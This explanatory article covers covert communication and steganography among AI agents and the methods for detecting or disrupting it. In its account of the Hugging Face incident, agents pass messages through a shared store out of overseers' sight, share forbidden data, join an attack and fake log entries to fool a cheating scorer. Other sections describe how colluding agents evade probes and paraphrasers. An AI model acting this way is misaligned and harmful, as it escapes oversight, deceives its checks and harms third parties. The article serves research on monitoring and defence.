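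An earlier version of the experiment was far less successful, with only two of 20 pairs forming a working channel when the researchers made the value confidential. All seven pairs formed one when the researchers openly allowed the sender to signal. However, the researchers also changed the report, the monitor and the feedback to the sender between the two studies, so the confidentiality instruction may not explain the difference. The ten successful Sol games came from a later design that built on the confidential study. They show that a channel can form, but success evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

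### When training supplies the code

The models' parameters stayed fixed in those games, but training can exert similar pressure over far more attempts. Motwani and colleagues describe the incentive by writing an agent's objective as J = g + h, where g is the main goal and h is the conditions attached to it. Suppose two trading agents earn 10 points by working separately and 14 by colluding, with a penalty of 8 if somebody notices. Open collusion then earns only 6, so training that rewards the total will favour hidden collusion if the agents happen to try it, whether or not either agent wants to deceive anyone.

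The argument assumes that hidden collusion is never caught and does not reduce the agents' payoff. If the monitor catches it with probability q, the expected total is 14 − 8q, which exceeds the total from honest work only when q is below one half. A larger penalty would lower that threshold. Motwani and colleagues also rank open collusion below honest work in their inequality, which is correct only when the penalty outweighs the gain. Their conclusion about hidden collusion does not depend on this ranking.

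In 2024, the main question was whether language models could use steganography at all. Researchers found that GPT-4 was markedly better than its predecessors at the component skills, including picking out simple focal points, but that models' steganographic abilities were still limited. They also reported that models could learn such skills through fine-tuning or from examples in their instructions.

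Mathew and colleagues (2025) studied codes that arise under optimisation. According to Dineen and colleagues, Mathew's team produced collusion in two ways. The first was to update the models' parameters. The second was to keep the parameters frozen while separate learner models read batches of labelled examples and rewrote the acting agents' instructions. The collusion was instrumental: the agents colluded because it helped them score. Some of the resulting strategies survived paraphrasing when the optimisation had included paraphrasing.

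The second method of Mathew and colleagues, like the games of Dineen and colleagues, leaves the acting models' parameters unchanged. But Mathew's learners saw the correct answers and could adjust the agents' instructions, whereas Dineen's receivers had to work out the code from feedback on whether their answers were right or wrong. Rewritten instructions also leave evidence that an operator can read, while a code that training has put into a model's parameters isn't written down anywhere.

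Training can also teach agents to look for a place to communicate. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed the recorded reasoning from past training runs and found rare cases of agents leaving notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves or to test what a system would accept. Agents that found the notes sometimes concluded that other agents were present and could help. The behaviour then earned rewards, and training reinforced it.

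OpenAI thinks unauthorised communication between its agents began as a side effect of training its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. The models seem to have kept working together on tasks where the tool was switched off. In one of the training runs behind the research model that led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data that an agent was not supposed to share, rose sharply.

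### A message board in a software store

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI meant them to work alone, each in its own isolated environment. But they all downloaded software packages from the same internal store, so something one agent wrote there could be visible to the rest.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared store asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. According to OpenAI, the agents could take part without breaking into anything because the company had given them all the same login.

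Staff unintentionally erased the board in early July. Heavy traffic from the agents knocked the store offline on 4 July, and the staff who investigated found signs of a break-in. Over the next two days they withdrew the shared login, restricted what agents could request and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new board. Earlier agents had written their notes in files, but the new ones put messages in folder names.

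*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The three researchers, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board within three hours of the first one. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI shut the board down on 20 July, when it disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages.

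The quick return suggests that erasing the messages did not remove the causes. The new store was still shared, and agents could still write to it with the minimal permissions they needed to install software. The model had also changed, and about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board existed. The agent that started the new main board appears to have worked out the method on its own after noticing traces of other agents in the store, and it did not know that a smaller board had appeared about five hours earlier. Because two boards appeared in one day, a single agent's lucky discovery is unlikely to be the explanation.

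The agents also had a strong reason to look for help. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part.

### How the agents understood one another

The messages on the board were mostly strings of abbreviated English and technical terms. Wijk and colleagues were surprised by how quickly agents understood messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. They suggest that the agents may already have had the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The same kind of shared expectation let separate copies of Sol agree on an order for the weather.

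Other conventions spread by imitation. Agents gave themselves names, marked questions and answers, and told others where to reply. Late on 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently independently, created its own because the main list had become too long. Its first correspondent had no mailbox yet, so the agent had to reply in the old way. Later that day other agents began copying the idea, and one mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

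On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature lets readers check who wrote a message but doesn't hide the message. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that acted on a signed message without verifying it.

The board also outlasted the agents that wrote on it. The agent that had started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed many of the others. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted the signing method. New agents can learn a public convention by reading the shared board, whereas a learned code like the one in Dineen's games is lost when the receiver loses its memory.

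### Hidden, or merely unwatched?

Press accounts such as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describe a "secret message board". On finding it, one of the agents called it a "covert mailbox" in its reasoning. The board was a covert storage channel, like a plain note in a log file that nobody reads. It was hardly steganography, because there is little sign that the agents tried to hide the messages.

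Anyone who opened the right part of the store could read the messages, though they were cryptic. Agents started them with the same two letters, and Wijk and colleagues believe they did so to put the messages at the top of the list that other agents saw. A sender who wanted to avoid attention would be unlikely to do that. The agents encoded the files they shared and split them into many pieces, but this is a common way to move a file through a system that accepts only short text. The switch from files to folder names also has a simple explanation, since OpenAI had just restricted what agents could do in the store. The agents also discussed the board openly in their reasoning, which OpenAI recorded.

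The agents did try to hide other things. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the records they examined, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The false entries they found were small trials, meant to fool the automated scorer that the agents believed would check their work for cheating. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. An agent also once encrypted private data before placing it on a public page, so outsiders could see that a file existed but could not read its contents.

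Some people at OpenAI had seen the message board. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using it. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert traced the activity to a test in which agents were using the store as an improvised message board, and the colleagues on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know of the board, or did not appreciate its significance, even in early July when their staff were repairing the store. The company's monitoring therefore had gaps, and the people who did notice the messages did not treat them as a reason to act.

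OpenAI says that the reasoning monitors it now uses would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about the board, but it is the company's own estimate. The monitors also depend on agents continuing to write such thoughts down.

Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They say that the copies made errors, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception by the copies. They also sorted the messages by visible form and content, which would not reveal a second message hidden in the choice of words. Even on a board that anyone can read, agents could agree on a code for such hidden messages and later use it somewhere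 else.

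## Detecting hidden messages

To find a message that ordinary reading misses, a monitor has to compare a message with ordinary text, a group of agents with honest groups, an agent that may know the code with one that doesn't, or a model's activations with those of honest agents. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. Each comparison needs different access, and an operator who has one kind often lacks the others.

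| What the detector compares | Access it needs | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A message with ordinary text | The messages, and innocent text from the same kind of agent | The sender matches ordinary text closely |
| A group's behaviour with that of honest groups | Messages, tool calls and timing for most of the agents, over many rounds | The agents signal rarely, or nobody links the records |
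| What two readers can do with a message | The message, a copy of the receiver to test safely, and a task with known answers | The receiver belongs to somebody else, or acts later |
| Activations with those of honest agents | The internal state of every agent, and labelled examples | The examples differ from real use |

### Rare messages and false alarms

Suppose one message in 100,000 hides something, and a detector catches 90% of hidden messages and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of ten million messages, 100 hide something. The detector catches 90 of them but also flags about 100,000 innocent messages, which is roughly 1,100 false alarms for every true one. At five minutes per alarm, an investigator would spend more than 90 hours for each hidden message found.

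If b is the share of messages that hide something, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − b) / (r b).

When b is tiny, a better catch rate barely helps. A detector that caught every hidden message would still raise 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more, but to reach one false alarm per true one, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine innocent messages in a million. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run the detector on about 330,000 innocent messages without a single false alarm.

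A second test can cut false alarms sharply if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If only messages flagged by both tests count as detections, two independent tests with the error rates above would catch 81% of hidden messages and raise about 12 false alarms for each one caught. But when one test flags an innocent message, perhaps because the message is badly translated, the other may well flag it too.

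Judging agents instead of single messages also helps, because a sender that leaks steadily gives the monitor many chances to catch it. If one agent in 1,000 leaks and the detector has the same error rates per agent, there are only 11 false alarms for each true one. The monitor has to keep a record of each agent's messages, as it did to catch the crude sender that used two words equally often.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen guilty case above a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most guilty cases when few false alarms are allowed. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested a detector of secret collusion that had an AUROC of 0.91. It caught 45% of attempts when allowed to flag 1% of innocent cases,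 and 24% when allowed to flag 0.1%. If one case in 100,000 were guilty, the stricter setting would still produce more than 400 false alarms for each attempt it caught.

### Comparing a message with ordinary text

Traditional detectors measure features of a text, such as how often certain words occur, and compare them with a sample of innocent text. Newer ones learn the features from labelled examples or ask a language model whether a text looks suspicious. These methods are inexpensive to run and need no access to the agents themselves. They can catch a careless sender, but not one whose output has exactly the same statistics as ordinary text.

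Strange wording is a poor clue to whether a text hides a message. Anwar and colleagues reproduce an oddly worded passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and say that it could be encoded reasoning or a harmless quirk. A detector that flags such passages will raise false alarms about models that merely write strangely and miss encoded messages that read naturally.

The text a monitor can read sometimes contains little evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case and then voted between a fair option and an unfair one. In 1,000 runs, some agents had secret instructions to push the unfair option without being noticed. When two or more agents had these instructions, they also had a private channel hidden from the monitor. In 57% of these runs, none of the colluders argued for the unfair option in public before the vote. At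 a 1% false-positive rate, a program that counted words caught 20% of the attempts, and two language models acting as judges caught 10% and 25%.

The researchers then built a reader that was given the option each member had publicly supported in every round, and it caught only 5%. They treat this as a ceiling on what anyone could get from the public record. But it can't be a ceiling on reading in general, because the word-counting program caught four times as many, so the wording evidently holds some clues beyond the positions members take.

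### Comparing what two readers can do with a message

A hidden message is meant to help its receiver do something, so Anwar and colleagues propose that an auditor give the same message to the suspected receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. If the message helps the receiver more than the sentinel, it probably contains something that only the receiver can read. The auditor needs no sample of ordinary text, and in principle the test works even on a message that matches ordinary text perfectly.

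The auditor chooses a task with known answers and a way to score it, such as the percentage of correct answers. The usable information in a message Z is the improvement in the best score that an agent can reach:

I = U(with Z) − U(without Z).

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements, I(receiver) − I(sentinel). Dividing it by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap,

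1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver),

which is the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver can get. It is 0 when both agents benefit equally and 1 when the sentinel gets nothing.

The security game of Dineen and colleagues is an example, although they did not analyse it this way. A receiver guessing among the four connections would be right 25% of the time. With Sol's updates, the experienced receiver was right 98.8% of the time and a copy without its history 26.2%. If that copy serves as the sentinel, the experienced receiver improves on guessing by 73.8 percentage points and the sentinel by 1.2, so the gap is 72.6 points and the normalised gap is 0.98.

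Anwar and colleagues first tested the measure on a code they controlled. The receiver saw a Qwen model's reasoning on mathematics, multiple-choice and coin-tracking problems, while the sentinel saw the same reasoning with some of the words in rot13. When the same model played both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0, with no words in rot13, to 1, with all of them in rot13. A much smaller sentinel gave negative gaps when few words were in rot13, because a weak model gains more from anyone's reasoning, so a mismatch in ability can hide a real code as well as create the appearance of one.

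They then trained models to reason about coin flips in code words. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also use "East" and "West". When the second model was the receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 against a sentinel that had learned no code words and 0.29 against the first model. In a separate test on the simpler code, sentinels that had more time to think worked out the meanings more often, and the gap shrank.

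In a third experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from up to 6,000 examples to write its reasoning in a cipher while it planted a backdoor in a program. The test was to recover the secret input that triggers the backdoor. More training widened the gap against every sentinel. GPT-5 sentinels recovered less than GPT-4.1 sentinels, perhaps because a model from the same family can partly read the cipher, or because GPT-5's safeguards interfered. The codes in all three experiments were plainly visible in the text, so the results show that the measure responds to a code but do not show that it can find one in natural prose.

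The result also depends on the auditor's choice of task. The researchers inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the reasoning, then enciphered the words but not the numbers. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to solve the original problem, because the numbers were enough to solve it, but rose sharply when the task was to spot the inserted remarks. An auditor who used only the first task would have missed the remarks. Anwar and colleagues suggest running a set of tasks, each based on a specific threat, but this covers only threats that someone has thought of.

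Information can be encoded even when the gap is zero. In another experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications and then decide each one from its own summary. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh one was accepted. The researchers penalised any mention of nationality and rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. The model's decisions became about 90% accurate, whereas the proper rule, comparing income with expenses, would have given 70%. But the original, untrained model could predict the decisions from the summaries just as well, so Anwar and colleagues do not count the tone as steganography. Whether it counts depends on which observer the sentinel is meant to represent, because a filter that searched for words about nationality would still have missed the signal.

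### When the receiver is missing or waits

The method works only if the auditor can replay the message, test the response without doing real damage, and see the effect during the test. Hidden reasoning meets all three conditions, since the receiver is the model itself. A leak to an outsider may meet none of them. If an agent hides an encryption key in its commit messages for somebody who will copy the repository months later, the operator has the messages but no access to the receiver. A sentinel that finds nothing useful in the messages proves little, because innocent messages would give the same result.

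One response is to try to create the missing reader. Dineen and colleagues built theirs from a record of the receiver's successful guesses, but an operator will seldom have such a record when the receiver is an outsider. Anwar and colleagues describe a method that Anthropic has used to look for hidden reasoning and that needs no such record. Anthropic collected a trained model's reasoning, had a second model paraphrase it, and then trained the original base model on each version. If the base model learns more from the unaltered reasoning, the paraphrase may have removed something encoded, or it may only have dropped an ordinary step in the argument. If there is no difference, the reasoning may still contain a code that the base model failed to learn.

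Even with the receiver at hand, testing a message takes time. If the message is sent before the test ends, a positive result can help an investigation but can't recover a leaked password. Holding each message until the test ends prevents the leak, but it slows the agent and requires two models to answer test questions about everything the agent sends. Anwar and colleagues suggest running cheap statistical checks first and the full test only on suspicious messages. This saves money, but the checks will pass any message that statistically matches ordinary text, which only the full test could catch. Running the full test on a random sample of messages avoids this problem, but will usually miss a sender that hides only one message.

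A receiver can also store what it has learned and act on it after the test, leaving no gap to measure. Anwar and colleagues consider this the main security weakness of their approach. A receiver that recognises the test could instead give worse answers on purpose. They argue that this is harder than cheating on an ordinary test, because ignoring the message altogether would look strange, so the receiver has to match the score of an unknown sentinel. The argument is weaker when the sentinel is a copy of the same model, because the receiver could then estimate how much of the message it would understand without the code and answer at that level.

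### Looking for coordination across many agents

When agents from different companies meet on a shared platform, the receiver of a hidden message usually belongs to someone other than the sender's owner. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, considers a market where suppliers' agents bid for contracts. A few of the agents secretly agree on who will win each round and signal it through the phrasing or timing of their bids. Every bid looks reasonable, and the market's operator can't inspect the companies' models, so steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, has to rely on the agents' messages, tool calls and timing.

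Ghanem proposes a detector that uses five signals. The first is the mutual information between what an agent writes and who wins, estimated over many runs. The second comes from shuffling the agents' identities in the records and checking whether the real pattern stands out from the shuffled ones. This test assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, which is doubtful in a real market, where one supplier may keep winning because its costs are lower. The other three signals are unusual wording, regularities in timing, and patterns in tool calls. A classifier combines the signals, and the operator sets its threshold using groups known to be honest, so that it flags no more than a chosen share of them.

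So far this is only a design. Ghanem labels the performance figures in the August 2026 paper as placeholders for an experiment still to come, so they are not evidence that the detector works. The theoretical part of the paper doesn't depend on them. If α is the false-positive rate and ε is the relative entropy between innocent and colluding behaviour, then the share of collusion that any detector can catch is at most

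α + √(ε/2).

Here ε is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With a false-positive rate of 1% and an ε of 0.005 nats, no detector can catch more than 6% of cases. If one decision in 100,000 involved collusion, a detector at that limit would raise almost 17,000 false alarms for each true one.

Colluding agents have to trade stealth for throughput, because sending more hidden bits per round generally pushes their behaviour further from normal and raises ε. Ghanem concludes that outside observers can do no better than chance below a threshold rate, and that detection becomes possible above it. He is right that giving agents tools makes collusion harder to detect, but he says that tools lower this threshold. By his own definition they should raise it, since extra carriers let the agents send more before they stand out.

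The threshold applies to evidence from a single decision, but evidence can accumulate across decisions. If 100 decisions are independent and each contributes 0.005 nats, the total is 0.5 nats and the limit rises from 6% to 51%. That is still only a limit, but colluding agents gain much less protection from being patient if the monitor keeps adding up the evidence. Ghanem warns that agents could spread a message over several sessions to evade a detector that discards its evidence after each one. He suggests linking sessions through stable agent identities.

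Linking agents to each other matters for the same reason when one party runs many of them. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split among several copies of a model got past monitors that checked each copy separately, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

### Looking inside the agents

An operator that runs the agents' models itself can examine their activations. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) did this with four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Their benchmark, NARCBench, includes 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. Each scenario has an honest run and a run in which some agents have a private channel for planning and instructions to steer the vote.

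The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the agents' activations. It finds the direction that best separates colluding agents from honest ones and scores a new agent by how far its activations lie along that direction. Five methods then combine information from all four agents. For example, one takes the highest score, and another measures how similar the agents' activations are.

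The most relevant test for hidden messages was a game of blackjack. A player who tracks the cards already dealt can tell when the remaining ones are favourable, and should then bet more. In the colluding runs, one agent counted cards and another placed the large bets. They invented a code in private, then played eight hands alongside two honest agents while the counter used the code to pass the count in ordinary table talk. The test included 20 colluding runs, each with a new code, and 20 honest runs.

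Without examples, Claude models that read the transcripts could not tell the colluding runs from the others. Even with examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs. The probes were trained only on the committees, yet for each of the four models the best method separated the two kinds of blackjack run almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

On Llama-3.1-70B, one method caught every colluding run with no false alarms, but it was tested on only 20 honest runs, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 14%. The best method also differed between models and tasks, so an operator would not know in advance which one to use. Collusion at blackjack also leaves evidence outside the models. Rose and colleagues measured whether the collusion had worked by checking whether the bets followed the card count, and a casino that could see the cards and the bets could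 do the same.

The probes did worse in six new kinds of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of the colluding runs at a 1% false-positive rate. The probes did worse again when nobody had told the agents to collude. In that test, two agents had to check each other's work, but a fault limited the length of their messages so severely that they couldn't do it properly, and sometimes they approved the work anyway. The best method distinguished these rounds from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five methods were no better than guessing. The agents put the collusion into words in only 2 of the 229 rounds counted as collusive. Rose and colleagues admit that some of the others may have been bad judgement, with no collusion for a probe to find.

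### Instruction or decision?

In NARCBench, every colluding agent has instructions to collude and no honest agent does, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions plus a note saying they had decided to refuse. A probe trained as in NARCBench could not distinguish the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46).

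A second problem with the original committee results is that the probes scored each run after the vote. At that point, a rule that only checks for votes for the unfair option reaches an AUROC of 0.99. Before the vote, when that rule has no votes to check, the NARCBench-style probe caught only 6% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe on examples that included refusers and other innocent lookalikes, and it caught 86% of attempts before the vote. The probe still relied mostly on the instructions. When the researchers removed them from the text the model was processing, the AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, with two other models and a code-review task. The probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which agents had the instructions but never acted on them.

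They did not repeat the blackjack game, but the same doubt applies to it. The colluding players had instructions that the honest ones lacked, so the near-perfect scores may reflect those instructions more than the hidden signals. A control group of players who knew the code but declined to use it would help settle the question.

A probe that detects instructions could reveal ones that an attacker had slipped in, though it is of little use to an operator who wrote the instructions. It might also reveal a goal that a model had learned in training. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned agents on colluders' replies until the agents pushed the unfair option without any instructions. The probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly. However, at the alarm threshold set earlier, it also flagged roughly a fifth to a quarter of the honest runs, so an operator would have to reset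 the threshold for each new setting.

The detector with the AUROC of 0.91 was meant to detect the decision to collude. It was trained mainly on agents that had all received the same invitation to collude and could accept or refuse. It caught 45% of attempts to collude, and adding more examples of agents that had accepted did not improve a simpler version of it. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

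Agents that know about a probe can partly evade it. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, the instruction-reading probe caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%. When they also told the colluders to avoid detection, it caught 55%. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss, but the agents had only been told to evade the probe, and training them to do so might make them better at it.

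All of these methods need the activations of every agent in the group. A company that runs its own models can record their activations, but a company that uses a closed model through an API can't, and neither can a platform that hosts other companies' agents. Ghanem suggests that companies willing to cooperate could give each other limited, audited access to activations.

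## Paraphrasing as a defence

Paraphrasing can work against hidden messages that a detector would miss, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. A second model rewrites every message before the receiver sees it, as wartime censors did with telegrams, so the rewriter's choice of words replaces the sender's.

### What rewriting removes

Suppose a comment has ten places where either of two words would do, such as "begin" or "start". A sender who shares a code with the recipient can hide 10 bits in those choices. If a paraphraser always writes "start" and treats the other nine pairs the same way, all 1,024 versions of the comment become identical and the hidden message is lost. Choosing each word at random would work equally well, because the result still wouldn't depend on which words the sender chose.

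The number of words a rewriter changes is a poor measure of how much hidden information it removes. A rewriter that swapped all ten coded words for the other word in each pair would remove nothing, since a receiver who knew about the swap could reverse it. One that keeps the sender's word 80% of the time and otherwise substitutes the other word still leaves 1 − H(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits in each place, or 2.8 bits in the whole comment.

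A paraphrase also has to keep the meaning, and a sender can encode data in whatever it keeps. Suppose the comment reports three of five equally relevant facts. There are ten ways to pick the three and six ways to order them, so the sender can choose among 60 comments and convey 5.9 bits. A rewriter that keeps the facts and their order lets all 5.9 bits through, however thoroughly it changes the words. It could sort the facts into a standard order, but not where a later point depends on an earlier one, and it can't change the selection unless it knows the other two facts. Emphasis can carry data too. If the sender may call a delay either "serious" or "manageable", that choice conveys one more bit, and a rewriter that removed such judgements would defeat part of the comment's purpose.

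### The first systematic test

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, ran what seems to be the first systematic test of this defence. They first showed that a model could benefit from a code in its own wording. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's, which took an intermediate step of working out the user's politics from biographical hints. The model matched the user 54% of the time when it answered at once, and 80% of the time when it learned to open with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a result of that step. Opening sentences picked at random gave no such benefit.

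For the main test, the researchers wrote programs that used language models to hide messages, because training a model to do it well would have been expensive. They reasoned that if paraphrasing could defeat these programs, which were probably better at hiding messages than any model would be, it would defeat models too. Each program answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased the answer, a decoder tried to recover the string, and GPT-4 judged the answer's quality before and after paraphrasing. The questions were 256 general requests and 254 mathematics problems. Two of the six schemes adapted watermarking, which nudges a model's choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text. The other four used invented names, a stated number, the choice of opening sentence, or a method the model devised.

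The paraphraser was deliberately weaker than GPT-4, which powered most of the senders, because a model able to read a hidden message might also preserve it. It was told to change the format as well as the phrasing. A "context-aware" version also saw the question and kept only what helped to answer it. Roger and Greenblatt added an evaluator that penalised suspicious answers, because some text, such as a name, can't be paraphrased. In one story, the sender named the town with a meaningless string of six letters, and the paraphraser rewrote the story but kept the name.

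Paraphrasing almost always left less than 2 bits per answer, reported as 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that most damaged answer quality got more than 1 bit through. By comparison, Llama-2-7B, the model behind the watermarking schemes, gave answers to general requests that each had about 783 bits of entropy. At 3 bits per kilobyte, sending a 256-bit key would take about 85 kilobytes of text, or some 14,000 words.

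That rate is an average, and it can hide an occasional complete success. One version of the invented-names scheme checked its answers for suspicious text before sending them, and it still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser. Its messages were 30 bits long, so by the researchers' formula about 8% of them arrived whole while the rest counted as noise. A sender that can try a dozen times has a working channel. They explain why this is hard to prevent. If the receiver and the paraphraser each notice an n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other, the average that gets through is roughly

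n q (1 − q),

because the message has to be noticed by one and missed by the other. Even if both notice it 90% of the time, a 30-bit message gets 2.7 bits through on average.

On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote itself. Replacing each message with a new one would be the surest defence, but it would lose this advantage by discarding the stronger model's work. On general requests, paraphrasing cut measured performance by 8%.

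Roger and Greenblatt's test left out an important kind of sender, one that searches for structures the particular paraphraser happens to leave unchanged. They reasoned that a developer could train the paraphraser after fixing the sender. The developer loses that advantage if the sender keeps adapting, as the pairs that learned codes through a paraphraser showed. Roger and Greenblatt also warn that the gap between the best model in use and the best model too weak to hide messages may grow until the weaker model can no longer properly paraphrase the stronger model's work.

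### When the meaning is the message

Anwar and colleagues tested signals in what a text says as well as in how it says it. They again used the loan summaries, where the correct decision depended only on the applicant's nationality and the summary could not mention it. They trained a Qwen model to signal nationality in six ways, and a copy of the model without this training then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each method. One set of instructions asked for a light rewrite that kept every detail, and the other told the paraphraser to disrupt every possible hidden channel while preserving the content. The table shows how often the receiver still made the correct decision.

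| Signal in the summary | No rewriting | Light rewriting | Aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Style of list | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary discusses | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

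The last two signals survived almost intact, even though the aggressive paraphraser had replaced at least two-thirds of the word pairs in those summaries. A faithful paraphraser could not have removed them, because they were part of the content it had to keep. The 38% for "employment" or "job" is oddly low, since a receiver with no information should be right about half the time. The paraphraser presumably tended to swap one word for the other, and a receiver that expected this could have been right 62% of the time by reversing its decisions.

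These results cast some doubt on a reassuring finding from Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025). Anthropic applied its paraphrasing test for hidden reasoning to 10,000 correct mathematical solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The base model did almost equally well on a standard set of mathematics problems whether it had trained on the originals or the paraphrases, which suggests that the original reasoning did not depend on a code in its wording.

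Anwar and colleagues object that a code which survives paraphrasing would give the same result as no code. When they paraphrased text using light instructions adapted from Anthropic's, a signal based on the choice between bulleted and numbered lists survived 96% of the time. Anthropic had used that kind of signal as its example of what to worry about. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the test can miss a code. Anwar and colleagues planted their codes on purpose, in a kind of text that leaves a lot of room for slant. Mathematics leaves less, though the approach a model tries first could itself be a signal.

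Paraphrasing can disrupt subtler codes even when it preserves the facts. In the security game of Dineen and colleagues, the original update stayed within the report and the rewrite kept the update's facts in only 28 of 160 cases. The receiver read all 28 of those original updates correctly, but only 12 of their rewrites.

A paraphraser can also expose a code instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning that used code words for heads and tails. They rewarded it when a model without the code gained as much from the rewrite as the receiver, which had the code, and penalised it when the receiver's answer changed. The steganographic gap almost disappeared, mainly because the paraphraser had in effect learned to translate the code, so the model without it could follow the reasoning. This looks promising for monitoring, but the training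 required a receiver to test against and a task with known answers, and the code was a handful of conspicuous words.

### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

Since rewriting has drawbacks, an operator may prefer to rewrite only the messages that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *StegoGuard-LM*, measured how much protection an operator loses by doing this. They generated 160 short answers with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and tried to hide a message in each by three methods: encoding bits in the choice of tokens, encoding bits in the choice between synonyms, and inserting invisible characters. All three methods worked for 104 of the answers, which gave 312 texts with hidden messages and 104 clean ones for comparison.

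A filter removed the invisible characters every time, regardless of the detector's output. For the other two methods, the result depended on which texts reached the paraphraser, a Gemma model with about two billion parameters.

| What the system rewrote | Token-choice messages stopped | Synonym messages stopped | Clean answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every text | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
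| Texts flagged by a sensitive detector | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Texts flagged by a detector set for few false alarms | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The paraphraser stopped 103 synonym messages when it rewrote every text, but just one when it rewrote only the texts that the cautious detector flagged. At that setting, the detector flagged one of the 104 synonym texts and one of the 104 clean texts, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. A better paraphraser would have made no difference, because the unflagged messages never reached it.

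Paraphrasing can remove a hidden message without anyone having to detect it, and putting a detector in front of it loses that advantage. A false alarm here causes only an unnecessary rewrite, whereas in an investigation it takes five minutes of somebody's time, so an operator can use a more sensitive setting. But the sensitive detector already flagged a third of the clean answers for rewriting and still missed 32 synonym messages. An operator who can tolerate that many rewrites should at least consider rewriting everything.

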